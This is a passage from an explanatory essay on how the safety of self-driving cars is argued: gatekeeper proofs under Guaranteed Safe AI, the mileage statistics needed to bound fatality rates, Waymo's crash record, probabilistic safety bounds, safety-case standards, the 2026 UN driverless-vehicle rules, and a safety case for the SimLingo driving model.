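The idea of proving a small component around an unproved AI system extends beyond cars. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general framework, Guaranteed Safe AI, that requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the system's actions satisfy the specification within the model. RSS is a small example. Its world model consists of equations of motion, and its specification is that the car causes no collisions.

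Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, agrees that directly verifying large transformers is probably impractical. He suggests putting a "gatekeeper" between the AI system and the physical world. The system would have to submit a proof with each proposed action, and the gatekeeper would check the proof before allowing the action. Checking a proof is usually easy even when finding it can be very hard, so the gatekeeper could remain simple. Omohundro answers the objection that reality is too complicated for proofs by arguing that every branch of engineering already uses simplified models of a complex world. Chip designers, for instance, get strong guarantees by following design rules, without having to simulate every atom.

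In a 2024 online debate about applying this reasoning to self-driving cars, a supporter of provable safety proposed combining a verified operating-system kernel, sensors with known failure rates and a gate that enforces RSS. The supporter first claimed that, if everyone followed the rules, such cars would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. Critics objected that a road may be more slippery than the car estimates, that software may misinterpret the road layout even when the sensors work, and that pedestrians do not move as the formulas assume. The supporter then narrowed the claim to accidents that the car causes, and added the assumptions to the title.

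One critic expected any such gate either to restrict the car too much to drive well or to allow actions that nobody can prove safe. Experiments since then partly support this. Perception Simplex has a proof, but it usually stopped for a harmless obstacle. The guard on TransFuser v6 lets the car drive fairly normally, but collisions remain. Synergistic Simplex does better than the critic expected, but only under the narrow assumptions of its proof.

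Another participant argued that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because the system would have to recognise everything it had never encountered. On this view, researchers should state their assumptions and measure progress by how far they can reduce them. That standard seems fair, and supporters in the debate accepted it.

Omohundro's comparison with other engineering is strongest for the motion of the car. Engineers can measure braking distances on many surfaces and add a margin, much as they do for the load on a bridge. The comparison is weaker for perception because a carmaker controls neither the weather nor what people leave on the road, whereas a chip factory controls its materials and tests its products. The lidar checker shows that a simplified model can cover part of perception, since geometry determines which stationary obstacles the checker must detect. Engineers have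 no comparable model for predicting whether a person at the kerb is about to step out.

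## What evidence is used where proof is missing?

Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers, although nobody has published a formal proof that their driving software is safe. Companies instead use tests, simulations and crash records to argue for its safety. Ullrich and colleagues think this is the right direction and want engineers to develop it into a systematic method they call data-driven safety assurance.

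Ullrich and colleagues start from the assumptions behind any claim of safety. In conventional engineering, engineers write these down, for example that the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² of deceleration, but in a learned system many are only implicit in the data, such as that the road will resemble the recordings. They argue that engineers have to use data to check such implicit assumptions.

Where proof is missing, engineers can gather evidence through a repeated cycle of exploration, observation and mitigation. They try the system in new situations, observe where it does badly, and respond. If a predictor's errors double in heavy rain, they can either keep the car off the road in heavy rain or change the predictor and test it again. They begin in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody, and move gradually to real roads under the supervision of trained staff. The real drives also show where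 the simulator is wrong.

Once the car is in use, out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. A simple version compares the numbers that an inner layer of the network computes for the current image with those for the training images. If they are far apart, the car can slow down or stop. The method can miss dangers in scenes that look familiar, as can the racing-car filter that became more cautious where the track looked unfamiliar.

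The method works for any architecture, so growing network size is less of an obstacle than it is for proofs. Ullrich and colleagues leave the details to future research, including how much observation is enough. That is hard to determine for rare events. In a system that is already fairly safe, serious failures are so rare that most of the data contain almost no information about them. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "curse of rarity".

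### How many miles without a death?

Suppose fatal accidents happen independently at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of driving m miles without one is then e^(−rm). To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is no higher than r, the fleet must drive so far without a death that a fleet with rate r would have had only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−rm) to 0.05 gives

m = 3.0/r.

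Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, did this calculation in 2016. Using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they got 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024 (NHTSA, 2026). At the 2025 rate, an automated fleet would have to drive 272 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the national one. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the distance to 294 million miles.

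By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the required distance, which once seemed out of reach for a test fleet. But that distance is enough only if nobody died, and Waymo does not report deaths separately. Its published rates imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, some of which may have been fatal. At the 2025 rate, one death would raise the required distance to 431 million miles, two to 572 million and three to 705 million.

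A fleet whose true death rate is half the human rate would still have a 78% chance of failing this test by having at least one death in 272 million miles. It would need to drive about 1.8 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is no worse than human drivers.

The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for a city taxi. It includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. It also counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. The overall rate is one crash per 200 miles, but each car has been in one crash per 100 miles. If a company counts every crash its cars are in and compares that rate with the overall one, its fleet looks twice as dangerous as it is. The same problem affects death rates when vehicles collide with each other.

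### What the crash record shows

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a comparison needs fewer miles. Waymo's figures to June 2026 give these rates per million miles:

| Outcome of the crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

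The counts include crashes in which another driver was at fault. Waymo's cars were in 15 intersection crashes with injuries, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, and in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 compared with 169, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

The 95% reduction in the most serious crashes is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Even an 85% reduction would be a large improvement.

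Waymo did the analysis itself, but the crash reports are mandatory and anyone can download the data. For the human benchmark, Waymo used police records from the same counties, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also adjusted the human injury crash rate upward, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human benchmark.

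The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and the five metropolitan areas have hardly any snow. The human drivers include drunk drivers and many people in older cars. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses the age of the cars. In 25 million miles of driving, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent models, compared with 92% fewer than drivers in general.

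An earlier version of the crash comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, passed peer review at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It found similar reductions, including one that Waymo puts at 92% for crashes that injured pedestrians.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers where they operate. It doesn't establish the same for deaths, and Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. A large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, but a rare software fault could kill someone without first causing many lesser injuries.

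Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These tests cover mistakes that people make, so they can't reveal mistakes that only software would make.

### What happens after a software update

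Waymo pools the miles from nearly all its software releases. Individual releases have too few miles for many comparisons, but an average over several years can hide a recent change. If the last 20 million miles came from a release with twice the usual rate of injury crashes, the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles.

Analyzing those 20 million miles separately could reveal a large increase in injury crashes. At the usual rate, Waymo would expect about 13, so 27 would stand out, but a 20% increase, to 16, would be indistinguishable from chance. Even if there were no deaths, Waymo could conclude only that the release is less than about 14 times as deadly as the average American driver.

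How much the miles driven before an update still matter depends on what the update changed. Most of the earlier record is still relevant if the update only affects how the car pulls over for passengers, but much less of it is if the update replaces the planner with a new end-to-end network. A proof also stops applying after the network is fine-tuned, but a verifier can check the same property again.

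Waymo evaluates every new release against fixed acceptance criteria before it carries passengers. The crash record is a later check on this process. A low injury rate across many approved releases is a reason to trust the process with the next one. That reason is weaker if the next release is very different from the earlier ones, or if the cars move to a city with snow.

### Bounding the remaining risk

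He et al. propose an approach between crash statistics and formal proof, which they call provable probabilistic safety. A formal proof would have to show that the vehicle never fails in any situation it will meet. Under their proposal, engineers only have to prove that the residual risk is below a threshold θ. The residual risk is the probability of failure averaged over all those situations, weighted by how often each occurs. The paper gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour as the corresponding threshold for aircraft.

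Engineers would first use formal methods to find a set of situations in which failure is impossible. For the rest, they would run many simulated drives and show that

observed failure rate + sampling error + vehicle error + environment error < θ.

The sampling error comes from running a limited number of simulated drives. The vehicle error is the difference in risk between the simulated car and the real one, and the environment error is the difference in risk between simulated and real traffic. If engineers can put an upper limit on each error, the true risk cannot exceed the risk estimated in simulation plus those limits.

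Sampling error is the easiest of the three to reduce, because a simulator can run dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road, a technique called importance sampling. If a certain kind of crash happens once in a million trips, the simulator can make the situation that leads to it 1,000 times more common and count each crash as one thousandth of a crash. It then takes about 100,000 simulated trips, instead of 100 million, to produce 100 such crashes.

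No amount of simulation removes the environment error. Suppose θ is one failure in a million trips. In reality, someone steps out from between parked vans on one trip in 1,000, but the simulator includes this on only one trip in 2,000. If the car fails in 1% of these cases, the simulator misses

(0.001 − 0.0005) × 0.01 = 0.000005,

or five failures in a million trips, which is five times the whole threshold.

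The proposal makes rare events more manageable. Engineers can correct this error by measuring how often people step out from between vans, which they can do in tens of thousands of trips, instead of observing thousands of real crashes. But they have to know that this situation matters. A hazard missing from the simulator adds nothing to the observed failure rate, and the error it causes is hard to bound.

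People may also react to the car, which can make a traffic model wrong just as it can undermine conformal prediction. He and colleagues suggest modelling most other drivers from recorded traffic, but assuming the worst plausible behaviour where people respond strongly to the car. It may be hard to tell which approach fits a given situation.

The paper is a roadmap, and it lists bounding the vehicle and environment errors among the open problems. Even a complete proof of this kind would allow failures in some situations. It would still be more useful than a mileage total, because it would show how much of the uncertainty comes from too few tests and how much from a poor simulator.

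### Safety cases and what the standards ask for

All this evidence needs to be combined in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts: claims, which are statements that can be true or false; evidence, such as test results; and arguments, which explain why the evidence supports the claims.

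For example, a company might claim that its car stops for pedestrians at crossings in daylight. It could split this into claims that the camera software detects the pedestrians, that the planner responds in time, and that the brakes work. Track tests and road data might support the first claim, and a formal proof might support the second. Lee and colleagues list formal methods as one of seven families of evidence, so a safety case can use a proof without needing one for every claim.

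This flexibility is also a weakness, because someone has to judge whether the evidence is enough. Lee and colleagues add that traditional safety cases relied on fixed specifications and predictable components. An AI model's behaviour may become clear only after training, and a supplier may update the model outside the car company's control. The safety case then has to change when the model does.

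Four documents are especially relevant to learned driving systems:

- ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, meaning hazards from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation occurs and whether people can control it. Higher ratings require more rigorous development. The standard recommends formal verification for the most critical software but accepts other methods.
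- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise although nothing is broken, such as a working camera that misses a pedestrian in low sun. It asks engineers to search for unknown hazardous situations and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.
- ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI in road vehicles. It was still a draft when Ullrich and colleagues listed it in 2024, and ISO published it that December. It covers training data, testing, monitoring in use, and the argument that the AI component is safe enough.
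- UL 4600 asks for a safety case for the whole autonomous product. It lists topics the case has to address but doesn't prescribe one technology or set a maximum crash rate.

None of the four requires a formal proof that a driving network is safe. Another standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, but it does not oblige carmakers to use them.

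Ullrich and colleagues support safety cases like those in UL 4600. They think ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 do not adequately address problems specific to AI, especially its dependence on data. They counted 102 related standards in development, so this area is likely to keep changing.

### The new international rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. There are two texts because countries belong to different agreements. The first, UN Regulation No. 185, governs vehicle approval. It covers cars, buses and lorries, among other vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks these rules. The second is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries can use as the basis for their own laws.

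UN News (2026) reports that the rules require the vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must support this with simulation, track tests and real-road trials, and the vehicles must record safety-relevant data. The summary of the technical regulation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) also lists a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after the vehicles enter service.

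Japan's representative, a co-chair of the group that drafted both texts, explained in March that the texts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The law firm Sidley likewise notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the technical regulation sets no single performance threshold. Published summaries of the rules do not list formal proof among the requirements.

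This flexibility is hard to avoid. Before launching its service, a company cannot have driven the hundreds of millions of driverless miles needed to show statistically that its cars cause no more deaths than human drivers. If regulators demanded a formal proof instead, they would first need the missing specification of safe driving. A safety case lets a company start with limited evidence, and monitoring can reveal whether the argument was wrong, but some errors will become apparent only on public roads.

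UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after adoption, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The two texts may take effect on different dates.

China is preparing its own mandatory standard. By late June it had finished the draft and begun the approval process, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), a report on a Chinese state news site. The standard adds standardised test scenarios and safety baselines for different levels of automation. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard will set detailed requirements for Level 3 systems, where a person must take over on request, and Level 4 systems, which don't need one within their operational design domain. Standardised scenarios make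 it easier to compare manufacturers, but they have the usual limits of testing, and companies may tune their systems to pass them.

### A safety case for an end-to-end model

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such an argument for SimLingo, a learned vision-language-action (VLA) model that drives in the CARLA simulator using a camera. SimLingo also accepts instructions in ordinary language, which creates a new kind of hazard, since a passenger might tell the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it.

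The team began with the kind of hazard analysis that ISO 26262 uses. They listed five functions of SimLingo, such as processing camera information and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as crossing an intersection, changing lanes and reversing. For each combination, they asked what would happen if the function failed. They added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction.

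From this, the team built a tree of claims, with the claim that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use at the top. Below it are claims that the system rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones, which the team divided further by driving situation. Each claim at the bottom needs its own evidence. The team turned the two branches about instructions into reusable patterns, with placeholders that engineers can fill in for another model.

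The tree of claims makes gaps in the evidence easier to find. If there is no evidence that the car refuses a dangerous instruction while overtaking, a reviewer can see exactly which claim lacks support without analysing billions of weights.

But the structure can't make up for weak evidence. Suppose SimLingo refuses all of 300 randomly chosen dangerous instructions at intersections. By the same calculation as for deaths, this shows with 95% confidence only that it would obey fewer than about 1% of such instructions. That limit may not hold if passengers phrase their requests differently from the testers. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions to future work, along with conflicts between what the camera shows and what the passenger says.

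The top claim of the safety case also covers only SimLingo's driving in the CARLA simulator, where other road users behave randomly. One reason given for the claim about accepting safe instructions is that the car would otherwise collect too many penalty points there. To use the argument for a real car, engineers would have to replace these conditions with real roads and passengers and gather new evidence for nearly every claim in the tree.
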